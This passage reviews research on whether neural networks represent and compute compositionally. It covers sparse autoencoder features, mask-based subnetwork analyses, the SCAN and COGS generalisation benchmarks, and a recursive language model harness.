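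Ma and colleagues' test measures effects on the output and doesn't use labels, so a feature that means nothing to people could have perfectly additive effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, studied hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of activation are less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. Choosing the 16 most active features probably selects many of these.

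Additivity is also a stricter requirement than compositionality. A feature for "not" might reverse the effect of a feature for "happy". The "not" feature could play the same role in every sentence, as a compositional part should, and still interact strongly with the "happy" feature. The test is too lenient in another respect, because Ma and colleagues fit a separate model to each prompt. A feature may therefore have different effects in different prompts without raising SAR in any of them.

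### Features that disappear when an adjective is added

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the features active in related prompts. If features are stable parts, the set for "yellow shovel" should be roughly the union of the sets for "shovel" and "yellow", so adding an adjective should add features without switching off those for the noun.

They first checked that SAEs can behave this way. In a toy model, each activation vector was a sum of known directions, each present with probability 0.2. They trained SAEs on these vectors and then presented two directions together. They compared the features active for the pair with the union of those active for each direction alone, and the IoU was mostly between 0.8 and 1. In a larger version with up to 5,000 directions, the scores were poor for SAEs with far too few features but high for wide ones.

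Real language models behaved differently. Bolik and colleagues inserted 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …", put up to five adjectives before each, and recorded only the features active on the noun itself. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features that were active for the bare noun, and longer phrases switched off more of them. This happened in Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models.

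The researchers considered two explanations for the losses. One is interference, which arises because feature directions are not exactly at right angles, so the direction for "yellow" can disturb the measurement of other features. They judged this effect too weak to explain losses of this size. The other is absorption, in which a specific feature, such as one for yellow tools, activates in place of a more general one for tools. But SAEs designed to reduce absorption had similar losses. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, up to about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, and most of these were close to zero on the noun rather than strongly suppressed. Some of the information may therefore have been available to the model before the features disappeared.

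The loss rate probably exaggerates how much of the noun's meaning changes. It counts a barely active feature the same as a strong one, whereas Ma and colleagues studied only the strongest. Some losses may also be correct: a feature for "word directly after an article" should switch off at "shovel" when "yellow" separates it from the article. Some types of SAE also keep a fixed number of features active, so a new feature has to displace an old one. Even so, researchers cannot assume that the same features will be active for "shovel" and "yellow shovel".

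The sets of active features did not match human categories especially well either. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most categories the overlap between feature sets had almost no correlation with these typicality ratings. Bolik and colleagues also grouped words by similarity and compared the groups with human categories. The best SAE matched the human categories less well than the model's raw activations did in five of eight models, and slightly better in the three largest Gemma 3 models.

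The toy model's directions occur independently, so its training data contains pairs of every kind. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test that held out some combinations, for example training on concepts 1 and 2 together and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The SAEs often failed to identify the concepts in new combinations. A slower method, which searches for the best set of features separately for each input, identified them almost perfectly when given the true directions, but not when given the directions the SAE had learned. The activations therefore contained the concepts, but the SAE had learned the wrong directions for them. A failure to find stable features in a language model could have the same cause.

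### What would count as an elementary concept

Zhang and Wang list five requirements for a good set of features. Each feature should stand for one concept, each concept should have one feature, the set should cover all the relevant concepts, no feature should go unused, and only a few should be active at once. These requirements do not determine how fine-grained the concepts should be. Templeton and colleagues found that one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest SAE corresponded to two narrower features in the next larger one and eleven in the largest, and any of these features could be treated as the basic unit.

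In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation vector is a weighted sum of directions from a fixed list, called atoms, with at most K atoms for each input. They prove that if the inputs cover every combination of K atoms thoroughly enough, no other exact description needs fewer than K features per input. Any description with a shorter list of directions needs at least 2K features for some inputs.

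In their example, a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word when the two appear together, but describing a tree on its own now takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient if the two also occur apart. If they always occurred together, the data would provide no way to separate them.

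The theory predicts that an SAE too small to learn every atom will still learn the most common ones, so its features should reappear in larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger size up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in the data.

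The theory also explains why general features sometimes disappear in larger SAEs. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With room for one feature, an SAE learns a mixture that is active for all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature is active for both animals. With room for three, it can learn all the atoms, and "pet" returns. Peng and colleagues observed this pattern for words that begin with "a". The table gives the share of words with each beginning that activated the "a" feature:

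| SAE size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip at medium size vanished when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active features per input as the largest ones. The general feature may therefore disappear because the limit on active features is too tight, not because the SAE has learned a better set of concepts.

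Features that recur across sizes and datasets are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. However, all these SAEs share a training method, which could produce the same artefacts each time. The tests used the final vectors of embedding models, whereas Ma and colleagues and Bolik and colleagues studied inner layers. The tests also did not measure effects on a model's output, so a feature that recurs in every SAE could still interact strongly with others.

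Another approach is to choose the concepts in advance. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) does this for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from text. The concepts included hair and eye colours, poses, objects and places. Each concept has a block of ten numbers that is the same in every prompt containing it and zero in all others. The researchers trained the blocks and a decoder together to reconstruct the embeddings of about 1,500 prompts. Each reconstruction is therefore a sum of fixed vectors, one for each concept in the prompt. Some image models' embeddings may approximate this form without such training.

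El Harzli and colleagues tested new combinations on scenes whose training prompts contained no character with blond hair and blue eyes. They replaced the brown-hair block with the blond-hair block and generated images from the new embeddings. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair colour changed correctly in all of them. They caution that hair colour may be an easy case and that edits sometimes altered other parts of the image.

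The image generator could thus use an embedding that combined these parts in a new way. But the researchers chose the list of concepts, and the method assigns a block to every concept on it. If they had listed "blond hair and blue eyes" as one concept, it would have received its own block.

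## Subnetworks that carry out one part of a task

Lepori and colleagues start from a known task, whereas a sparse autoencoder can be trained without any knowledge of the task the network performs. In *Break It Down*, they trained networks on two-part rules, then looked for a set of weights that handles one part and can be removed without disrupting the other. They say a network shows structural compositionality if it breaks a task into subroutines, runs each in its own subnetwork and combines the results.

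### Learning a mask over the weights

The image tasks are odd-one-out puzzles in which the network must find which of four pictures of simple shapes breaks a rule. Under the rule "inside and in contact", a picture must contain a shape inside another and two shapes that touch. The other two rules each combine one of these properties with the number of shapes. In one of the two language tasks, a sentence follows the rule if its subject and verb are both singular. The rule in the other concerns reflexive pronouns, such as "himself", and the words they refer to.

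For each part of each rule, Lepori and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Train a network on the full rule and freeze its weights.
2. Choose one part, say "inside", and collect puzzles that this part alone is enough to solve. Learn a mask that marks each weight 1 (keep) or 0 (remove), so that the remaining weights solve these puzzles. A penalty on the number of 1s keeps the mask sparse.
3. Test this subnetwork on new "inside" puzzles and on puzzles that require "in contact" instead.
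4. Reverse the mask, which removes the subnetwork from the original network, and test what is left on both kinds of puzzle.

Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, so it can't choose between 0 and 1 directly. A technique called continuous sparsification gives each weight w_i a score s_i and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\sigma(\beta s)\odot w\big) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\beta s_i)$$

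Here 𝓛 is the loss on the "inside" puzzles, σ is the sigmoid function, ⊙ multiplies each weight by its own mask value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number β starts at 1 and grows during the search. With β = 1, scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give mask values of 0.62 and 0.38. With β = 100, the same scores give values of almost exactly 1 and 0. The search changes only the scores, so every weight it keeps has its trained value.

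### What each kind of network should do

Lepori and colleagues subtract accuracy on the other part from accuracy on the chosen part, for both the subnetwork and the remainder. These invented figures show three possible outcomes for a mask trained on "inside". Guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| Outcome | Subnetwork: inside / contact | Difference | After removal: inside / contact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
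| Compositional | 92% / 30% | +62 | 31% / 88% | −57 |
| Entangled | 81% / 79% | +2 | 34% / 35% | −1 |
| Unclear | 92% / 30% | +62 | 28% / 27% | +1 |

In a compositional network, the difference is positive for the subnetwork and negative after the subnetwork is removed. In an entangled network, the same weights carry out both parts of the task, so both differences are close to zero.

The outcome may be unclear because the mask includes weights that both parts need, such as those that detect the outlines of shapes, so removing them impairs both. The network may also have no separate "inside" part, and the search may have assembled one from weights that normally do something else.

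### Separation in half of the tests

With two parts per rule, there were six tests for each image architecture and four for the language model. The table gives the number of tests in which each difference was statistically significant:

| Architecture | Tests | Subnetwork | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (images) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Wide ResNet50 (images) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| BERT-Small (language) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
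| Total | 16 | 16 | 8 |

Subnetworks that specialise in one part of a task were easy to find, but removing them selectively damaged that part in only half of the tests (5 of 12 on images and 3 of 4 on language). Four tests are too few to conclude that the parts of language tasks are easier to separate, and the comparison also does not distinguish the effect of the task from that of the architecture.

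The table leaves out ViT, an image transformer, which never reached 90% accuracy on the full rules. One ResNet50 reached only 75.9%. A network that has not mastered a rule may lack separate parts for that reason alone.

The count of eight may be too high, because Lepori and colleagues chose the mask search settings to maximise the score after removal. It could also be too low if some networks have a spare copy of a part. Such a network would still do well on "inside" after losing one copy, even though it had kept the two parts of the rule separate.

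Lepori and colleagues also repeated the procedure on networks that had first trained on other data without human labels. They conclude that this pretraining makes the structure of language models more consistently compositional. But two of the pretrained BERT runs failed, so this evidence comes from fewer networks than planned.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) suggests a reason for such uneven results. Training often fails to find a compositional solution even when the task has one, and succeeds only within a narrow range of network depth and connection density.

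### Whether the search creates what it finds

A mask can produce a working network just by selecting weights, without changing them. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, trained only a mask over a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights. The resulting subnetwork classified ImageNet photographs as well as a fully trained ResNet-34, a standard network smaller than the Wide ResNet-50.

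This works because a network has so many subnetworks. If we treat the subnetworks as independent, and each has a probability q of solving a task by luck, the probability that none of S subnetworks solves it is (1 − q)^S. Real networks have millions of weights, but even 40 weights have 2⁴⁰ subnetworks, or about a trillion. If one in a billion of those solved the task, about a thousand would.

Subnetworks of random weights can also translate text. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) trained masks over random weights to translate German into English. When every weight was random, their best subnetwork scored 29.45 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a trained transformer scored 34.66. The subnetwork kept half of the weights, the proportion that allows the largest number of different masks. With trained word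 embeddings and a wider network, a subnetwork of otherwise random weights reached 34.14.

A random network is therefore a useful control. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, compared masks on the language model BERT with masks on copies whose weights they had reset at random. Each mask came with a small trained classifier for the output. The scores are out of 100:

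| Task | Pretrained BERT | Random layers, trained word embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Finding grammatical relations | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Finding names | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |

The gap is large for grammatical relations, so most of that success depends on what BERT had learned. The gap is much smaller for parts of speech, which are often predictable from the word alone. In these tests, Cao and colleagues kept or removed whole neurons. Masking individual weights allows many more possible subnetworks and might do better on a random network.

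All 16 positive results for subnetworks in *Break It Down* are weak evidence on their own. The search used training examples for one part of the task and favored discarding every weight that part did not need, so it could produce a subnetwork specialized for that part even if the original network did not handle the parts separately.

The eight significant results from the removal test are the main evidence for structural compositionality. If the search had built an "inside" detector out of weights that the network uses for other purposes, removing those weights would disrupt those purposes, and there would be no reason for the damage to fall mainly on "inside". When the damage does fall mainly on "inside", the network was probably already using those weights for it.

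In a control with random networks, Lepori and colleagues could distinguish the difference after removal from that of a random network in three of six ResNet50 tests and all four BERT tests. The comparison does not list Wide ResNet50, the architecture in which Ramanujan and colleagues found the capable random subnetwork. Lepori and colleagues also reused the mask settings chosen for the trained networks, which may not suit random ones.

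This control is little evidence of whether the search can create a function. A random network is still random after any subnetwork is removed, so it should guess on both parts of the task, and the difference between its scores on them should be near zero whether or not the removed subnetwork could do the task. Comparing the subnetworks themselves is more informative. If a mask on a random network solves "inside" puzzles as well as a mask on a trained network does, then the trained network's result does not show that training produced an "inside" part.

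### Separate parts that the network does not reuse

A part that passes the removal test may still work in only one context. In the earlier study *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used masks to test separately for specialisation and reuse. They first trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and found that the two operations relied on partly different weights.

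They then gave networks four numbers, a, b, c and d, and trained them to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. An efficient network would learn addition once and use it for both pairs. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on one pair, reversed it and tested the remainder:

| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
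| Feedforward | all others | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | all others | 2% | 100% |

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes its input in steps, so it could have added the pairs one after the other with the same weights. Instead, both networks learned addition separately for each pair. By the standard of *Break It Down*, this is nearly perfect separation. But a network that learns each operation separately for each position could learn to add the first pair and not the second, which is the kind of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

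Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same weights in the same format. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving data, so the weights that move the numbers also transform them.

Csordás and colleagues also tested networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained each network on all kinds of command, so it could handle every combination. They then trained a mask on commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while the other words also appeared in combinations. The resulting subnetwork did poorly on commands that combined "jump" with other words, and the mask had removed almost half of the LSTM's output weights for the action "jump". They conclude that the network had learned special weights for particular combinations, although one set of rules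 covers them all.

The sparsity penalty could also explain this result. The mask's training commands never combined "jump" with other words, so the penalty favored removing weights that matter only for those combinations. Even a general mechanism for longer commands needs some weights that connect it to the action "jump". The search could remove these weights and keep the rest of the mechanism, and the network would then appear to have learned "jump" combinations separately even if it had not.

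### Joining subnetworks together

If subnetworks are real building blocks, researchers should be able to combine them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested this on a transformer with 58 million parameters trained on ten operations that edit strings of symbols. They looked for the set of components responsible for each operation, called its circuit. They masked neurons' activations rather than weights, and replaced each excluded activation with its average instead of zero.

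They first tested the method on small transformers compiled directly from programs for four of the operations, where the correct neurons are known. The search recovered all of these neurons. This is direct evidence that a mask can find an existing mechanism, although compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones.

They then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either. These are the results for three of the operations on the string A B C:

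| Operation tested | Correct output | Circuits merged | Accuracy of each alone | Accuracy merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C | repeat + reverse | 90%, 0% | 80% |
| reverse | C B A | swap + reverse | 27%, 96% | 45% |
| echo | A B C C | repeat + reverse | neither can do it | 78% |

The merged circuit for "echo" can do something that neither original circuit can, which Mondorf and colleagues take as a sign of some modularity. Another merged circuit, made from those for "swap" and "reverse", scored only 33% on "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end.

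The result for "echo" is difficult to interpret as composition. "Repeat" gives A B C A B C, and reversing that gives C B A C B A, so performing one operation after the other never produces A B C C, the output of "echo". The full transformer could already do "echo", and the merged circuit contains more of the transformer than either original, so it may simply have recovered enough of the neurons that "echo" uses. Adding an equal number of randomly chosen neurons to the "repeat" circuit would test this. The low score on "reverse" shows that merging can impair a circuit that works well alone.

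In a larger merger, *CircuitTree* (2026) joined 39 separately found circuits into one that transcribes syllables, a task none of them had been selected to perform. The merged circuit was 64.8% accurate, compared with 66.0% when the circuits ran independently.

### A subnetwork that generalises better than the whole network

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) searched for subnetworks that handle held-out combinations. They trained small transformers from scratch on 80,000 artificial English sentences. The tasks were translation into Japanese and semantic parsing, which converts a sentence into a logical formula for its meaning.

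In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The tests moved them to two new positions:

- indirect object: "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat"
- subject: "The friend in the room broke a cup"

After training each transformer, Kumon and Yanaka used the method of Cao and colleagues to find a subnetwork for each new position. These are the average accuracies over three runs:

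| Task | New position | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation | subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Semantic parsing | indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Semantic parsing | subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

On sentences like those in training, the whole networks were almost perfect and the subnetworks scored between 94% and nearly 100%. So the transformers seem to contain a better solution than you would expect from their answers. Similarly, the model with a low prior for blue separates colour from shape but still gives the wrong colour.

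However, the mask search used part of the generalisation set, including correct answers for sentences with phrases in the new position, which the original training had withheld. The subnetworks were tested on other sentences of the same kind, so their scores do not measure generalisation to an unseen structure. The masks also kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights in each layer, and masks in this range work well even on transformers with random weights. Kumon and Yanaka cite the method's low complexity as a reason to trust it, but they do not report a control with random weights.

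They examined how the subnetworks reach their answers. By their definition, a compositional solution relies on syntax, meaning where phrases begin and end (constituency) and which words depend on which (dependency). They used LEACE to erase this information from the activations at every layer, so that no linear readout could recover it. If a subnetwork needs the information, its accuracy should drop sharply.

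For indirect objects, erasing all information about constituency reduced the subnetworks' accuracy almost to zero. Erasing only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects reduced it much less. A fully compositional solution should have failed in both cases, because it depends on information about what "in the room" modifies. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the better-generalising subnetwork is partly non-compositional, because it uses syntax but can also get the right answer in some other way.

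In the subject position, by contrast, erasing information about phrases that modify subjects reduced accuracy almost as much as erasing all constituency information, so the subnetworks' correct answers did seem to depend on the relevant syntax. Erasing information about phrases that modify direct objects improved accuracy, especially in semantic parsing, apparently because the subnetworks had learned to associate modifying phrases too closely with direct objects.

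Kumon and Yanaka checked that the erasure was thorough and selective. After erasure, linear readouts almost never recovered the erased labels for a whole sentence. Word-by-word translation accuracy, which does not depend on syntax, fell only slightly, for example from 90.1% to 88.8% in the whole network when constituency was erased. A nonlinear trace of the syntax could have survived, but the collapse after full erasure suggests that the networks mostly use the linear part.

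The researchers also repeated the analysis at different stages of training. In translation, the accuracy that survived erasure was mostly stable after 200 passes through the data, while the subnetwork's full accuracy kept rising until pass 500. They infer that the transformer learned the non-compositional solution early and the syntactic one gradually. But the mask search may have created the non-compositional solution from its labelled examples. If it created a similar one at every later stage, the surviving accuracy would also stay stable.

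A final experiment avoids this problem because it tests the whole network. Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences in which relative clauses, such as "who lives here", modified direct and indirect objects. The training data then showed that an indirect object can have a modifier, but still never included one modified by a phrase like "in the room". Accuracy on the indirect-object test rose by about 40% in both tasks. It rose only slightly when they erased the information about indirect-object modifiers, so most of the improvement depended on that syntactic information.

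## SCAN and COGS: testing sequence models on new combinations of known words

Kumon and Yanaka's transformers were almost perfect on familiar types of sentences but failed when a familiar phrase moved into the subject. SCAN and COGS are the best-known tests of how models handle new combinations of known words. They require only a network's answers, not its weights or activations.

To build such a test, a researcher writes the rules of a small artificial language and chooses which combinations to hold out of training. The trained network is then tested on the held-out combinations and on a control set of new examples that resemble the training data. A network that does well only on the control set has learned the task but does not generalize to the held-out combinations. If it does poorly on both, the problem may have nothing to do with new combinations.

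### Commands and actions in SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The network has to turn each command into a sequence of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

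Lake and Baroni tested 180 designs of recurrent network, which read the command word by word and then write out the actions one at a time. They divided the commands between training and test in four ways:

| Split | Training | Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | commands that need up to 22 actions | commands that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
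| "turn left" | "turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| "jump" | "jump" alone, and all commands without it | "jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

Each score belongs to whichever design did best on that split, so the low ones are not due to an unlucky choice of network.

The random split is the control, and it is easy. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right. Most commands join two shorter ones with "and" or "after". Even when the training set held just 2% of the commands, every shorter command in the test set appeared in it, eight times on average, so the network mainly had to join familiar halves.

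The large gap between "turn left" and "jump" comes from where their actions appear in training. LTURN also occurs in the output for "walk left" and many other commands, so the network is trained on combinations of LTURN with other actions. JUMP occurs only as the output for "jump" by itself. The network's vectors for "run" and "look" had a cosine of 0.73, but the vector for "jump" had a cosine of at most 0.15 with any other command's vector.

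Even the success with "turn left" was not systematic. In a typical run, one network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn expected networks to have arbitrary gaps of this kind.

On the length split, a network might produce the right actions but stop too soon. Lake and Baroni tested this by forcing the networks to produce the correct number of actions. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% for the best network on this split, but only from 13.8% to 23.6% for the design that performed best overall. Stopping early therefore explains some of the failures, more for some networks than for others.

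### Whether the training data settles the answer

The training data for the "jump" split fits both the rule a person would assume, that "jump" combines with other words just as "walk" does, and the rule that "jump" always stands alone. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) makes this point and attributes models' failure on the split to real biases in the training set.

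Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3% with 8 such commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. This gradual rise is better evidence than the original 1.2% that the network had not learned a general rule, because a learner that treats "jump" as one more verb should need only a few examples to handle all the rest.

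A follow-up by the same researchers, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), avoided the ambiguity by holding out new arrangements, such as "jump around right", of words the networks had already seen in combinations. The networks generalised considerably better, but according to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally.

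Success on SCAN may also be specific to SCAN. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reverses the task, so the network reads the actions and must recover the command. Models that did well in the original direction did not necessarily do well in reverse. Lake and Baroni warned that a mechanism that copies words into the output might solve SCAN without helping much elsewhere.

### New words and new structures in COGS

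Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a larger fragment of English. The network reads a sentence and writes a logical form, a formula for its meaning. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes:

$$\text{cat}(x_1)\ \text{AND}\ \text{smile.agent}(x_2, x_1)$$

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. The formula means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is a smiling event whose agent is x₁. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly.

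The test set has 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 sentences of each. In 18 of them, the structure is familiar but a word is new to its place in it. Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalisation. The other three require structural generalisation, because the structure itself is new:

| Type | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog |
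| Structural, phrase moved | Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned |
| Structural, more clauses | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced |
| Structural, more phrases | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor |

Lexical generalisation is the easier type. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares it to filling fixed templates. A network could store the pattern for "X liked Y" whole and insert "hedgehog" for Y.

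Kim and Linzen trained small networks from scratch, and all scored between 96% and 99% on the control set. On the new combinations, transformers averaged 35%, LSTMs 32%, and LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions 16%. Accuracy on new structures was zero or near zero. Transformers with five times as many parameters did no better. Increasing the number of training examples for each word from one to 100 helped, but it could only help in the lexical cases.

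The overall score hides this difference. A network that solved every lexical case and no structural case would score 18/21, or about 86%.

Some of the structural failures may be due to length. When sentences had more nesting than in training, 90.3% of the errors came from ending the formula too early. The control sentences with the longest formulas help separate the two problems, because their structure is familiar. LSTMs got 68% of these right but only 2% of the sentences with extra phrases, so length does not explain their failure. Transformers got only 13% of the long control sentences right, so length could explain much of their failure.

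Moving a phrase from the object to the subject is a cleaner test, because a sentence like "The cake on the table burned" is short. However, a learner that has only seen such phrases attached to objects could reasonably infer that subjects never have them. Kim and Linzen answer that children probably don't hear these phrases in every position either, yet learn a general rule. They admit that their setup simplifies the problem children face. Kumon and Yanaka's last experiment, which added other kinds of modifier to the training data, suggests that the ambiguity about where modifiers can appear matters.

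### What raised the scores

Researchers have since improved greatly on these early scores. Systems that infer explicit grammar rules reached 100% on SCAN by 2020. For COGS, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, compare several approaches:

| System | Main change | COGS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | pretraining on a large body of text | 89.8% |
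| LeAR | architecture designed to learn a grammar | 97.7% |
| T5-base with CSL | extra training data from a learned grammar | 99.5% |
| Codex with step-by-step prompts | the prompts break up each sentence | 99.2% |

Drozdov and colleagues used simpler logical forms without numbered variables, so their result is not directly comparable with the original 35%. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the COGS formulas that strongly affect accuracy. Its revised version of COGS removes redundant symbols and accepts any answer with the right meaning, regardless of order or numbering. Bruns (2025) reports in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* that a small transformer trained from scratch scores about 89% on one form of this version.

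Much of the original failure therefore came from having to write formulas in a particular notation. But the same transformer gets only 19.7% of the sentences with a moved phrase right. It often attaches the verb to the nearer noun, reading "The cake on the table burned" as saying that the table burned. Bruns hand-wrote a program in a language that compiles to transformer weights, and it gets 92% of these sentences right, so the difficulty lies in learning the solution. Lake and Baroni's later meta-learning method solved over 99% of the lexical cases in the original COGS but 0% of the structural ones.

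With large language models, researchers could skip training on the task. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model 8 examples of how to split a SCAN command and 14 of how to translate one. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates them in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt.

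This method was 99.7% accurate on the length split. With the same 14 translations but without splitting commands, the model scored about 16%. Both versions wrote repetition in a short notation, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script later expanded. The notation removes part of the original challenge by shortening the answers, but since both versions used it, the difference in scores comes from splitting the commands, which the researchers had shown the model how to do.

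Drozdov and colleagues' method for COGS relies even more on the researchers' knowledge of grammar. A series of prompts leads the model through the analysis of each sentence, and a selection procedure picks relevant examples from 89 that the researchers chose by hand to cover the verbs and verb phrases. These results show that the model can apply a compositional procedure, but not that it would find one by itself.

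### Recent results for language models

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two language models on SCAN and COGS directly. They compared ordinary training, in which the model imitates the correct output one token at a time, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes whole answers and receives a reward for each correct one:

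| Model | Training | SCAN length | SCAN "turn left" | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | imitation | 11.9% | 69.0% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | reinforcement | 18.5% | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | imitation | 18.4% | 78.1% | 82.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | reinforcement | 22.7% | 79.1% | 83.2% |

These models have billions of parameters and extensive pretraining, but they do about as well as the recurrent networks of 2017 on SCAN's length split, and worse on its "turn left" split. Their COGS scores are all below 86%, so they could have failed every item that tests new structures. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

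Reinforcement learning mostly helped the models choose among answers they could already produce. When Fu and Liu sampled ten answers to each long SCAN command, at least one was correct for 23.8% of the commands after either kind of training.

SLOG, a successor to COGS, tests 17 kinds of new structure and no lexical cases. Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, combined a pretrained language model with a grammar. The network assigns a grammatical category to each word, and fixed rules combine the categories into a logical form. The scores for T5 and Meta's LLaMA in this comparison come from 2023:

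| New structure | T5 | LLaMA | Wei's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases nested 3 deep | 93.1% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Phrases nested 5 to 12 deep | 16.6% | 20.6% | 97.8% |
| Phrase attached to the subject | 0.8% | 28.9% | 94.5% |
| Clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses, 5 to 12 deep | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| All 17 kinds | 40.6% | 40.1% | 90.7% |

Wei chose the 26 categories to cover the structures in COGS and SLOG, including relative clauses and questions. The high score is therefore evidence that a network can supply the right inputs to a compositional system, but not evidence that the network itself has become compositional.

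Agent systems divide the work in a similar way. A harness is the software around a language model that controls what text each call to the model receives and what happens to the output. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) studies a harness called the Recursive Language Model (RLM). The RLM stores a long input outside the model. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of a language model and combines the answers.

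Suppose a program must count how many questions in a long list ask about a place. It labels the questions in small batches and adds up the results, so the same program works for a hundred questions or ten thousand. The list may be far longer than anything in training, but each call to the model receives a batch of ordinary size. Zhang and colleagues describe these calls as "locally in-distribution".

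They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model's scores often rose during training, but little of the improvement carried over to the long versions. With the RLM, scores on long tasks closely followed those on short ones. A harness that could run code but not make further calls to a model also did well when a program could solve the whole task, such as following links in a graph, but did poorly when each piece of text required a judgement.

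Some of the training also transferred between subjects, for example from classifying questions to identifying spam. Zhang and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter model for the harness on easier, artificial tasks. In the same harness, the trained model outperformed the original by an average of 26.9% on a set of hard benchmarks and used about half as many tokens.

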